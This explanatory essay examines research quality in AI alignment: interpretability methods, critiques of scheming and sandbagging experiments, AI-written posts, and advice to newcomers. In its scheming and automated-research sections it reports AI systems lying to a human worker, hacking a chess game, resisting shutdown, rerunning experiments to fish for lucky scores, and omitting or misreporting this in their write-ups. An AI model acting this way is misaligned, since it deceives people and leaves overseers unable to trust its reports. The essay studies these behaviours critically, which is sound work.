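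Smith and colleagues stopped giving priority to basic research on SAEs but kept using them to explore data and unexplained behaviour. They planned to compare versions of a model, study models trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason step by step before answering. They also guessed that interpretability researchers as a whole had invested too much in SAEs.

Later in 2025 the same team announced that it would judge its methods by practical tasks, the strategy that started the argument between Ngo and Shah. The SAE study had already used such a task, one that anyone could describe without mentioning interpretability, so an attractive explanation of the model couldn't count as success.

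*Stop Probing, Start Coding*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, attributes part of the failure of SAEs to the encoder, the step that turns x into z. An SAE applies the same quick formula to every input, whereas older methods search for the best set of components for each input. The paper also reports that linear probes can fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. DeepMind's near-perfect result was for one task, so a newcomer who now uses a linear probe for everything because it beat SAEs would be repeating the same mistake.

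These results don't show that SAEs are useless. Smith and colleagues were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a probe on their task, because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of concepts inside the model. They also thought it very hard to tell which faults researchers could fix.

### Scheming and the talking apes

Researchers who study *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its makers don't want, have to draw conclusions about the system's motives as well as its performance. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares these researchers' methods with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

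Early ape language researchers reported that a chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs of American Sign Language and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. But her trainers were raising her like a child and mostly wrote down what impressed them. They didn't work out how often an animal making many signs would produce a sensible pair by chance.

The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped to show that his chimpanzee, Nim, could use language. He recorded the training sessions and counted Nim's signs. The videos showed that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, much as the sound of the floor had cued Young's rats. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs that repeatedly demanded an orange. Terrace concluded that Nim was signing more or less at random until he got what he wanted. After he published this, funders withdrew and the research largely collapsed.

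Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think scheming is possible and important enough to deserve better experiments. They criticize the research for relying on anecdotes, leaving out control conditions, failing to specify what would count as scheming, and describing results in terms of beliefs and desires, but add that not every study has all of these faults.

In a well-known anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA and falsely told the worker it was blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model couldn't. Since the full transcript isn't public, readers can't tell how much the researcher encouraged the lie.

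Another study examined *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. In a control condition, they told it to answer correctly. Summerfield and colleagues point out that this shows only that the model can follow either instruction. It doesn't show that the model would choose to fail without being told to.

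They also suggest a control that would fit many of the experiments. Researchers often give a model two conflicting instructions, such as finishing a task at all costs and letting someone shut it down, and report that it sometimes resists the shutdown. The control would keep the conflict but make the subject harmless. For example, a model told to recommend one dessert might also learn that another is better, and it may waver between them. If it wavered as often over the desserts as over the shutdown, the shutdown experiment would give little reason to think that the model cared about survival.

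The missing check here is whether a mundane explanation fits the results. Researchers can sometimes test this by looking more closely at results they already have. One study of models playing chess against a very strong program included unexpected moves in its definition of a "hack", though these might simply have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues still thought the claim of hacking was justified for OpenAI's o3, because it had tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of its games. DeepSeek R1 tried this in 8% of its games.

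One reply to the paper argued that whether an experiment needs controls depends on its purpose. If a developer claims that a model always follows its rules, a tester needs only one clear violation to refute the claim, and doesn't have to show how often violations happen or why. The author wanted this kind of testing to produce a full list of the violations users might face. This is a fair defence of many demonstrations of bad behaviour, because a model that disables its overseers has done so even if it only took an instruction too literally.

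The defence doesn't cover claims about how common the behaviour is or what the model was trying to do. A newcomer who copies the format of a famous demonstration, with its fictional company and incriminating emails, can show that a new model will sometimes behave badly in that story. To show that the model tends to scheme, the newcomer would have to vary the story and find out which details the behaviour depends on.

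The field has partly corrected itself. Summerfield and colleagues noted that more researchers were using controls and statistics, and that some had begun to register parts of their analysis in advance. Evidence about "evaluation awareness" has also improved. An earlier study found that models could often tell whether a transcript came from a test, and concluded that models know when they are being tested. Summerfield and colleagues objected that sorting other people's transcripts is a different ability from recognising one's own situation. In a later Anthropic experiment, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often without the pattern associated with being tested. This is better evidence than a correct answer about a transcript because it connects the pattern to the model's own behaviour during a test.

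## When an AI system writes the research

Until recently, a newcomer who produced working code, plots and a complete paper had usually learned something along the way. Now a newcomer can get all three from a language model. This makes the charge of copying more serious, because readers can infer less from the form of the work about what its author understands.

An invented example shows how AI can make a paper's appearance weaker evidence of understanding. Suppose half of the newcomers who attempt a paper understand their project and half don't. Without AI, 60% of the first group and 5% of the second finish something that looks like a paper, so about 92% of these papers come from people who understand them. With AI, the two rates rise to 90% and 80%, and the share falls to 53%. People who understand their projects now produce 50% more papers, but a reader who judges by appearance can identify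 them little better than chance.

Using AI to review the papers doesn't solve this. *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark on reproducing the claims of machine-learning papers, cites an experiment in which language models scored AI-generated papers 6.1 out of 10, while human reviewers gave the same papers 3.8. For another paper-writing system, the share of papers judged comparable to the human original was 14% or 82%, depending on which model judged them.

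### What LessWrong's moderators describe

Around July 2025, the LessWrong moderator Raemon reported that 10 to 20 new users a day were writing posts about an "emergent", recursive process they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. Their evidence was usually a conversation in which they had prompted the model to play an AI that was becoming aware. A colleague counted an average closer to 8 a day for the previous month, up from less than 1, not including another 80 comments that month.

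These figures don't show how common such experiences are, because chatbots were sending people to LessWrong. One reader spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to publish this kind of material, and they all suggested the site.

About eight months later, in early 2026, Raemon wrote that the moderators were getting far fewer of these posts but more submissions that looked like interpretability research. Typically the author and ChatGPT had spent months on experiments such as removing parts of a model or altering its internal activity. The author often admitted that their degree was in another subject, but had made what seemed a reasonable effort to check the work. The moderators disagreed about whether a couple of these were legitimate.

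A commenter asked whether the technical work was real. Raemon guessed that the authors might well have built and run the code they described, but said they evaluated the altered model by asking it simple questions in English that "don't really mean anything". For example, if a researcher changes a model's internal activity and then asks whether it feels freer, the model will give some answer, but that answer is no evidence of what the change did. The researcher would at least have to check whether a random change of the same size produces similar answers.

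Raemon thought these authors were sincerely trying to enter the field but lacked "layers and layers of judgment". Most came to LessWrong only after finishing a project, when the AI told them to post it there, and they had little interest in scrapping it. Raemon thought the site should probably do more for them, starting by telling them their first round of work was "basically fake" and showing them how to start over.

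The commenter who told the two coding stories about missing reasoning and missing know-how also suggested that experienced researchers could publish open questions for people at different levels, with examples of results they would find interesting. Including a next step makes this critique more useful than most accusations of fakery.

Another participant pointed out that LessWrong had accepted weaker posts from students because feedback helps them improve. AI-written posts may soon meet that standard, and feedback on them may not help anyone learn. The participant proposed a separate channel for student work, though moderators would still have to identify the submissions from students who wanted to learn.

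Someone else in the discussion regretted spending so long on a comment and posted a version by Claude Opus 4.6, which they said took about a tenth of the time. Readers found it emptier than the original. The commenter reread it and agreed, writing that AI text is "good enough at first glance" that people easily forget to criticise it as they would their own.

### Rules about the writing

LessWrong's earlier policy barred first-time writers from submitting any AI-written text. Established users could use AI if they spent at least a minute per 50 words, left out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoided typical chatbot style. The moderators later admitted that the style rule had amounted to a ban, which they enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else.

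In early 2026 LessWrong replaced these rules. Authors must now put text that an AI wrote or substantially edited into a labelled block. The site automatically rejects posts, including those by established users, that score above a threshold on an AI-text detector. New users can use the blocks, but moderators are unlikely to approve a first post made up mostly of them.

The main justification is that readers treat a post as testimony. A reader may ask why the author is so confident in a claim, and an author who didn't write the sentence may discover that they aren't confident in it. One moderator partly disagreed, and thought it more important that a writer implicitly vouches for each statement as interesting and worth adding to the conversation. The AI-assisted interpretability posts lacked that kind of vouching, since their authors usually couldn't say why the experiment mattered.

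Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that he often dictates a post, has Google's Gemini turn the recording into a draft, and then edits the draft. His examples included the DeepMind post that started the argument between Ngo and Shah. The moderators replied that his posts were fine, and the detector had scored them zero. So heavy AI use doesn't show that an author hasn't thought about the subject.

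Authors can also misjudge their own drafts. Another user, two-thirds of the way through a long series written in much the same way, told the moderators that the result was hardly different from their normal writing. The user later decided that the drafts were "basically useless" to anyone else and replaced almost every sentence. They mostly blamed their own dictation, which had left out steps that were clear to them but wouldn't be to other readers.

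The policy doesn't restrict AI-written code, or ideas and arguments that an author developed with AI help, as long as the author writes the text. Someone could therefore describe a meaningless experiment in their own words without breaking the policy. Writing it out might make them notice the problem, but the policy doesn't guarantee that.

Disclosure is also easy to imitate. The EA Forum (2026) asked authors to declare their use of AI, but found low-effort AI-generated posts that began by claiming the author had substantially edited and endorsed them. In July 2026 its moderators started trying automatic labels based on a detector's score.

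### Ten alignment failures with a score

AI systems can also do useful alignment research, at least when success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the job of fixing small open models. The ten failures they chose were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

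Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results. If an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see the benchmarks' names but not the test questions.

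For each benchmark, the score was the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

fraction closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that went from 0.60 to 0.80 had closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the nth root of the product of n fractions. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 0.33 but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on some benchmarks and ignoring others.

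The agents mostly proposed variations on well-known methods. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals involved training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following an earlier paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. A newcomer who did this might well be accused of copying. Here it mattered much less whether the agents understood why the methods had worked before, because the tests showed whether their proposals worked.

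The improvements also generalised beyond the original tests. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark withheld from the agents. The methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also did better in almost all open-ended audits, in which another AI invented scenarios to provoke the bad behaviour. When agents worked with a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't generalise.

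As a comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year in technical safety had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. But the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. Starting some agents from the humans' ideas didn't improve the results.

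The study gives good evidence that agents can reduce failures that people already know how to measure. It gives less assurance about side effects. The trained models became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods passed the check for lost ability because it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training.

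The researchers chose the benchmarks after reading roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate. The agents therefore didn't have to decide what would count as deception, or whether a test had construct validity. The researchers had already done much of the reasoning that critics say newcomers leave out.

They also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, an agent reran the same method to try to get a luckier score. Others copied a benchmark's format into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these became the reported method for any failure. But a newcomer working alone with a chatbot is unlikely to have a hidden benchmark and a second AI reading the code.

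### Projects without a score

Agents do worse when they have to decide for themselves what would answer a question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, although the agents had done all the engineering without help.

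The agents proposed ideas close to the original authors' ideas, then tested them on small hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. They had AI reviewers criticise their drafts dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that humans later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and kept the flawed design. A paper written this way can list its limitations thoroughly, much as Feynman asked, without containing an experiment worth reporting.

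The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with a different model and different software, nearly all of the same faults appeared.

Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, found similar problems in write-ups. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models had to invent a new training method. Both reran almost identical training to get better scores by luck. One noted in its working that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its final report. The other left them out of its report. Both reports also explained their mechanisms in detail, much like the decorative mathematics that Lipton and Steinhardt criticised. Readers could discover that the mechanisms did little only by checking the experiments.

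In another Epoch AI test, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too little room to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A newcomer who asked for this experiment would receive a real number from code that had run, and would have to ask why so many answers were missing to see the mistake.

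Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. A newcomer who asks a model for a project may therefore get a good topic but a poor experiment. Newer models still fall short of Epoch AI's staff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's real work. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

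### Where weak work is easiest to miss

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a 2025 essay that some alignment research is much easier to evaluate than the rest. The easiest tasks have a number that should go up, as in the study by Chen and colleagues. Empirical alignment research is harder, but it resembles ordinary science, which people have a fairly good record of judging. People check conceptual research mainly by thinking about the argument, which Carlsmith considers a comparatively weak test. Experienced alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good.

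Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating a piece of research and evaluating the process that produced it. A researcher who can't fully check a colleague's argument may still have good reason to believe the colleague tried to get it right. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI. Someone who posts AI-assisted work may be sincere, but a reader can infer little from that about the steps they left to the model.

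He is still optimistic that automated empirical research could help with conceptual work, for example by testing ways to supervise AI or detect deception. But he is discussing systems at least as good as the best human researchers, with people working hard to evaluate them. An unsupervised newcomer with a chatbot has neither a system that capable nor people working to evaluate it.

By this reasoning, weak AI-written work should be easiest to miss in conceptual papers. Chen and colleagues deliberately avoided such hard-to-judge problems, naming eliciting latent knowledge as an example. But an empirical paper also makes a conceptual argument, that its result will matter for more capable systems. A language model can write a fluent version of this argument for almost any experiment, and rerunning the code won't show whether the argument is sound, even if every number is correct.

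## When copying teaches, and how to check a project

Several philosophers and sociologists of science think people become researchers largely by copying other people's work. If they are right, some of what critics call cargo-culting is a normal stage of training, and the practice newcomers lose by leaving the code and the writing to a chatbot could be important.

### Learning from solved problems

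In a 1970 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn described something that science students regularly report. They read a chapter, understand it perfectly, and then can't solve the problems at the end. The chapter might give Newton's second law, f = ma, which relates force, mass and acceleration. But students have to turn it into a different equation for each situation:

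Free fall: mg = m d²s/dt²

Pendulum: mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt²

Here s is the distance fallen, l is the pendulum's length and θ is its angle. A student can know the law and still not know how to get to the second equation. Students usually manage it by seeing, sometimes with a teacher's help, that the new problem resembles one they have already solved. Kuhn called the solved problems that members of a field share *exemplars*. He thought students learned things about nature from exemplars that they couldn't learn from the law alone.

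Established scientists also model new problems on old solutions. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and he came to see this as like a pendulum with all its weight at one point. Huygens then treated a real pendulum as a collection of these simple ones, and Bernoulli found a way to treat water leaving a tank like Huygens's pendulum. Water with just enough speed to climb back to the surface, a height h above the hole, must leave the tank at √(2gh). People used to state the law behind these cases as "Actual descent equals potential ascent". Kuhn thought those words would mean almost nothing to someone who didn't know the problems.

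In a chapter of Mizrahi's *The Kuhnian Image of Science* (2018), the philosopher Lydia Patton compares graduate students learning standard techniques to monks copying texts. On her reading of Kuhn, trainees rebuild the skeleton of a great achievement before they add anything to it. This is a good defence of a newcomer who rebuilds a well-known toy model before having a question about it. Students working through textbook problems also lack a question of their own, which is what the LessWrong user jam-mosig objected to in groups that read papers.

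### Skills that nobody has written down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi pointed out in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that someone can ride a bicycle with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how they keep their balance. He thought much of science was like this. Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority* quotes him on how apprentices pick up the rules of an art by watching a master, including rules that the master doesn't know about. Polanyi thought people could learn these hidden rules only by imitating someone, to some extent uncritically.

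This makes it harder to test for copying by asking an author to explain each part of a project. The sociologist Harry Collins found a case in which that test would have given the wrong answer. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser, the TEA laser, and Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied other laboratories' attempts to build one. The device was fairly cheap and could fit on a bench, and the journals had good information about it. But in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) Collins recalls that nobody succeeded from written articles alone. Those who tried built something that looked like a laser but produced no beam.

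The wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode had to be short, because a longer one had too much inductance, which slows changes in the current. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. Someone who had visited a laboratory with a working laser would build a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor near the electrode. People didn't realise that the inductance mattered, so a visitor could succeed by copying a frame without knowing what it was for, and the builders who failed had copied too little.

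Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger built a theory of learning on this kind of contact, after looking at groups such as midwives, tailors and meat cutters. New Learning Online's *Lave and Wenger on Situated Learning* describes their central idea, "legitimate peripheral participation", as learning by immersion in a community. David Chapman, a writer who used to work in AI, explains the phrase in *Upgrade your cargo cult for the win* (2016). *Participation* means doing the work alongside people who know how. It is *legitimate* if the group accepts the newcomer and agrees on a role for them, and *peripheral* if they start with simple, low-risk but useful tasks. Because the work is useful, senior members have good reason to check it carefully.

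Chapman uses this theory to defend imitation. He argues that people can only begin as scientists by doing cargo-cult science, going through the motions until they gradually see the point. He doesn't think the islanders went wrong by imitating, or even by using straw and wood, since a working airport can be crude. He once landed at one in Alaska that was just a dry river bed with the larger rocks removed and a tiny shed for supplies. He also imagines a group that learns every ground-crew manual perfectly but has no part in real aviation. It still gets no planes, because no airline would use its uncertified airport.

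A MATS fellow who takes on part of a mentor's project fits Lave and Wenger's theory well. Someone who works alone from published papers and discusses the work only with a chatbot is closer to Chapman's group with the manuals. Chapman also says that almost all scientists get stuck at the imitation stage. He gives no figures, but if he is even partly right, an apprenticeship isn't enough to get past that stage.

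### Skills for later work

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research applied a similar argument to alignment as a whole. He doesn't think any technique proposed so far could solve all the problems of aligning superintelligent models. But he thinks working on these techniques builds abilities that better research will probably need, such as doing machine-learning experiments and running large, well-coordinated teams. Some practical lessons may also carry over. For example, training on human ratings is a step towards methods in which an AI helps the raters.

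He admits that later discoveries could make the techniques useless, as deep learning did to a lot of computer vision research. The argument about skills would still partly hold, since computer vision researchers could take their experience to the new methods. But it doesn't follow that any particular project teaches a skill worth having. Shlegeris thought it unhealthy to work only to learn, because people learn much more when they are really trying to do something useful.

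He also wanted researchers to keep admitting that their methods were insufficient, and thought they often failed to distinguish work that will probably help from a strategy that might be enough. One commenter worried that people could use arguments like his to avoid noticing that an approach is hopeless, and asked what steady progress on the field's ability to propose better approaches would look like. A newcomer can similarly ask which later project would use a skill and whether there is a quicker way to learn it.

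### How much feedback alignment provides

All these defences of copying depend on feedback. People who copy a step without understanding it learn from it only if a result or a mentor exposes what they missed. Kuhn's students find out that they missed something when they can't solve the problems. The laser builders found out when they switched the machine on, because a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke.

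Collins had planned to compare the lasers with detectors for gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space and time. In 1972 he realised that his plan had failed. Physicists still disagreed about whether such a detector should pick up waves at all, so he couldn't tell which detectors worked. Repeating an experiment didn't settle the matter, because they also disagreed about what counted as a proper repetition. To reject the first claimed detection, physicists had to persuade each other that its author had mishandled his data. The first accepted discovery came in 2015, after nearly 50 years of experiments.

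An alignment project often gives researchers feedback on some questions but not others. A researcher who plants a fault in a model can see whether a detection method finds it, much as a laser builder can see a beam, but can't see whether the method would work on a system more capable than people. So newcomers can learn by imitation how to train a model or run a control, and the results will correct many of their mistakes. They get much less correction on their choice of projects, which is what most of the critics complain about.

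Mentors can supply some of this judgement. At the minimum of an hour a week, a fellow spends 12 hours with a mentor over a 12-week programme. A doctoral student who meets a supervisor for an hour a week, 40 weeks a year, gets 160 hours in four years. Many fellows will get more than the minimum, or an extension, but a first project still leaves little time to pick up judgement by watching a mentor.

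It is also less clear whom to copy in alignment. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that an exemplar suggests new puzzles, ways to solve them, and a standard for judging the answers. In what Kuhn called the pre-paradigm period, a field has no agreed exemplars, and competing schools spend much of their energy arguing about fundamentals. Alignment fits this description fairly well. One fellow might learn from a theorist that evaluations aren't alignment research, while another learns from an evaluator that theory never applies to real systems. Kuhn thought a group's ways of seeing were worth passing on because they had survived long use, and few of alignment's have been in use for long. Following a master's example uncritically is therefore riskier here than in physics.

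### Advice to newcomers

Akash and Thomas Larsen tried to put some of the missing judgement into words in *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* (2022). In two of the traps, people prepare for too long because they think they have to read all the literature before having ideas, or spend years on mathematics and computer science. Akash and Larsen think someone can get near the frontier in six months to a year. In another two, newcomers lose sight of the purpose of their work. They might study machine learning for months without knowing which problem it is for, or adopt a senior researcher's agenda without understanding how it would help with alignment as a whole.

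The other traps are mostly about deference. When newcomers don't understand something, they assume they are stupid, though the author may have explained it badly or be wrong. They also treat a well-known way of dividing up the problem as a fact about the world. And when two people disagree, they often put it down to different intuitions and move on, instead of working out where those intuitions come from and what predictions follow from them.

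The warning about other people's agendas conflicts with Lave and Wenger, who would expect an apprentice to help with a senior person's work before fully understanding it. Akash and Larsen worry that someone who doesn't know an agenda's purpose won't know what a solution has to achieve. That matters most when a fellow has to choose the next experiment, so a mentor could reasonably let the fellow start before understanding the purpose, as long as they understand it before they have to choose alone.

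Akash and Larsen also warned that people could overcorrect on every point. Someone told not to spend years on mathematics, for example, may never learn the parts they need. A commenter noted that many researchers who have made important contributions do have doctorates, and that nobody is close to solving alignment. The commenter asked how anyone could know that the advice produces good research, and not just people "vaguely similar to existing researchers who are thought of as successful". The post gives its authors' observations and doesn't compare people who followed the advice with people who didn't, so readers can't tell from it.

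*An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (2023) recommends teaching judgement directly. It argues that independent alignment researchers need to be unusually good at the philosophy of science because their field hasn't settled its basic methods. University students are supposed to absorb this skill from supervisors over several years. The letter's author doubted that this works well even at universities, and expected it to work less well in a programme lasting months. Among the previous cohort's seminars, the author found only two that came close to the subject, a debate about interpretability and a session on technical writing.

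One of the organisers replied that MATS wanted fellows to develop breadth, depth and originality. In winter 2022–23 it had run several workshops on research strategy, and support staff had offered regular one-to-one sessions on the subject. It planned more workshops for the summer and was reviewing its whole curriculum. The letter's author answered that MATS already seemed to be doing most of what the letter asked for, though this hadn't been visible from outside.

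Another reader called the letter "just wrong" in several ways, and defended engineering as a way to learn to think concretely about complex systems. The letter's author thought it more efficient to read about other people's mistakes. The history of the TEA laser supports the reader's view, since good written information wasn't enough to build one. Seminars might also give newcomers more impressive words for projects they still can't judge, though seminars can introduce questions that a busy mentor never raises. Neither side offered evidence that either kind of training had improved anyone's research.

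### Proposing plans and breaking them

Some researchers prefer exercises in which newcomers criticise their own ideas. John Wentworth trained about a dozen people this way at MATS in summer 2022. He believed that most newcomers start with the same few bad ideas, and guessed that about 75% of those from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI. He estimated that most people take about five years to get from their first idea to something plausibly useful.

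In Wentworth's main exercise, the alignment game tree, people propose solutions, look for ways they would fail, then try to repair them. His group also spent two days learning to predict what he would say about a plan, and a third day on the same exercise with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In between, teams argued about their ideas, and most participants changed direction several times. Wentworth's tentative impression was that the programme had saved the median participant about three years.

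Wentworth judged this result by whether participants' project ideas resembled those of someone three years further along. Participants who had practised predicting his objections would produce ideas he objected to less. A fairer test would have had other researchers with different views rate proposals from before and after, without knowing which were which.

A commenter also worried that people who kept an imaginary Yudkowsky in mind would start thinking in a crude version of his terms. Wentworth replied that participants could predict Yudkowsky's objection and still disagree with it. Another commenter considered the supposedly bad ideas reasonable research topics that newcomers had mistaken for complete solutions.

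TsviBT recommends a similar exercise, and thinks newcomers should do it five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. They might break five existing proposals, do something else for a while, then come up with one or two of their own and break those. TsviBT advises beginners to work mainly on complete plans for a safe and useful AI, because someone working on a single component can too easily assume that another part of the plan will handle the difficulty.

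For example, a newcomer might propose training an AI on people's ratings of its actions. A friend points out that the AI could fool the raters, as in the example of the vault and the camera. The newcomer adds a second AI to report any deception. The friend asks how they would train the second AI to be honest if people can't tell when its reports are false. The plan has moved the difficulty from one AI to the other without reducing it. TsviBT suggests drawing a broad conclusion from each failure and then attacking that conclusion too. Here the newcomer might conclude that no plan works if it depends on people noticing every deception, and then look for a plan of that kind that does work.

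This gives people quick feedback on a part of the work where experiments can't provide much. But the quality of the feedback depends on the person trying to break the plan, who may reject a sound one or miss a fatal flaw. TsviBT described the advice as better than nothing and reported no results from people who had tried it.

### Checking a small honesty benchmark

A newcomer can check an experimental project more directly. Suppose Marta has ten weeks to build a benchmark for honesty. She bases it on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. She writes 100 questions about medical myths, uses a language model to grade the answers, and finds that newer models score higher. In her draft, she claims that models are becoming more honest and that this is encouraging for the alignment of superhuman AI.

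Marta could start by asking what each part of her benchmark is for. TruthfulQA uses common misconceptions because a model trained on human writing may repeat them. Her medical myths serve the same purpose. But she calls the score "honesty", and a model that repeats a myth it learned as fact isn't lying. To measure honesty, she needs to know how a model answers when it has no reason to mislead anyone. The automatic marker saves time, but it may mark some myths as correct, so she should also mark a sample by hand.

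Marta then asks which result would change anyone's mind. Nobody would be surprised that newer models know more about medicine, and if they had done worse, she would probably have blamed her questions. So she changes the experiment. She first asks each question plainly. Then she tells the model it works for a shop selling a remedy, and that the owner wants customers to believe the myth. Some people expect more capable models to resist the owner, while others expect them to go along more skilfully. Marta asks a few people on each side to write down their predictions before she runs the experiment.

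Before writing new questions, she also runs the original TruthfulQA on two models with published scores, following Feynman's advice to the psychology student. If the published score is 60% and she gets 45%, something in her setup is different, perhaps because her code is cutting off long answers. She would have made the same mistake in her own benchmark, where she had no published score to check against.

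Suppose that two of her models then give these results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when asked plainly | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Of those, false under pressure | 12 | 27 |
| Still correct under pressure | 48 | 63 |
| Share of correct answers abandoned | 20% | 30% |

Under pressure, B abandoned a larger share of what it knew. Counting true answers, as Marta did in her first draft, would still make B look more honest, by 63 to 48, because B knew more to begin with.

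Next she looks for simpler explanations, starting with chance. If she treats the two sets of questions as separate random samples, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 60 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 90) ≈ 0.07

The gap between the models is 0.10, less than one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be luck. With 400 questions and the same rates, the standard error would be about 0.035, and luck would be a much less likely explanation.

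The models might also change their answers for reasons unrelated to the owner's wishes. Marta can ask each plain question twice to see how often the answer changes when the question stays the same. She can also add a control in which the model works for the same shop but the owner wants customers to have accurate information. If 30% of B's correct answers change there too, the shop setting is enough to explain the result. Even if the control rules this out, B may just be following an instruction, so Marta can say that it gives false answers under instruction but not that it wants to deceive anyone.

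Finally, she asks which difficulty the project addresses. It tests whether a model will state what it knows when someone in charge wants it to say something else. It doesn't test ELK, because Marta knows every answer. She could get a little closer to ELK by asking about a document that the model has read and its judges haven't, and keeping a copy to check the answers herself. If there isn't time for that, she can state the limitation and drop the sentence about superhuman AI.

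| | Weak version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Are newer models more honest? | Do models abandon answers they know when an owner wants them to? |
| First step | Write new questions | Reproduce TruthfulQA scores for two models |
| Test | 100 questions, each asked once | 400 questions, asked plainly twice, under pressure and in a control |
| Score | Share of answers that are true | Share of known answers abandoned, compared with the control |
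| Difficulty | Alignment of superhuman AI in general | Honesty under instruction, where people can check the answer |

The repaired version takes more work, though most of it is rerunning the same questions. It also makes a narrower claim, which readers can check.

### What these questions miss

Marta could get all of this right and still find that someone has already published the same comparison, so the questions don't replace a literature search.

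They also can't detect a mistake that nobody has thought of. The laser builders who worked from a circuit diagram could have explained what the capacitor was for, but they wouldn't have mentioned the length of the wire, because they didn't know it mattered. Marta's benchmark may have a similar fault, so before collecting all her data she should show it to someone who has built several benchmarks and would notice the fault immediately.

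A newcomer can also learn to give good answers without doing the thinking, especially with a chatbot to write them. Chapman cites Campbell's law, which says that people find ways to game any explicit evaluation standard. If fellowships asked every applicant these questions, applicants would soon have polished replies. A mentor can learn more by asking an unexpected follow-up question, such as what Marta would conclude if the models abandoned more answers in the control than under pressure.

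The questions help more with improving a project than with finding one. Polanyi (1966) wrote in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* that no rules can account for how people find a good idea to start an inquiry. A researcher who notices something odd in a model and studies it for a week may have no prediction, no control and no idea which difficulty it relates to, and could still find something important. The questions would also count against a beginner who spends a month reproducing TruthfulQA exactly, since the expected result wouldn't change anyone's mind. That might still be the best use of the month, as long as the beginner calls it practice.
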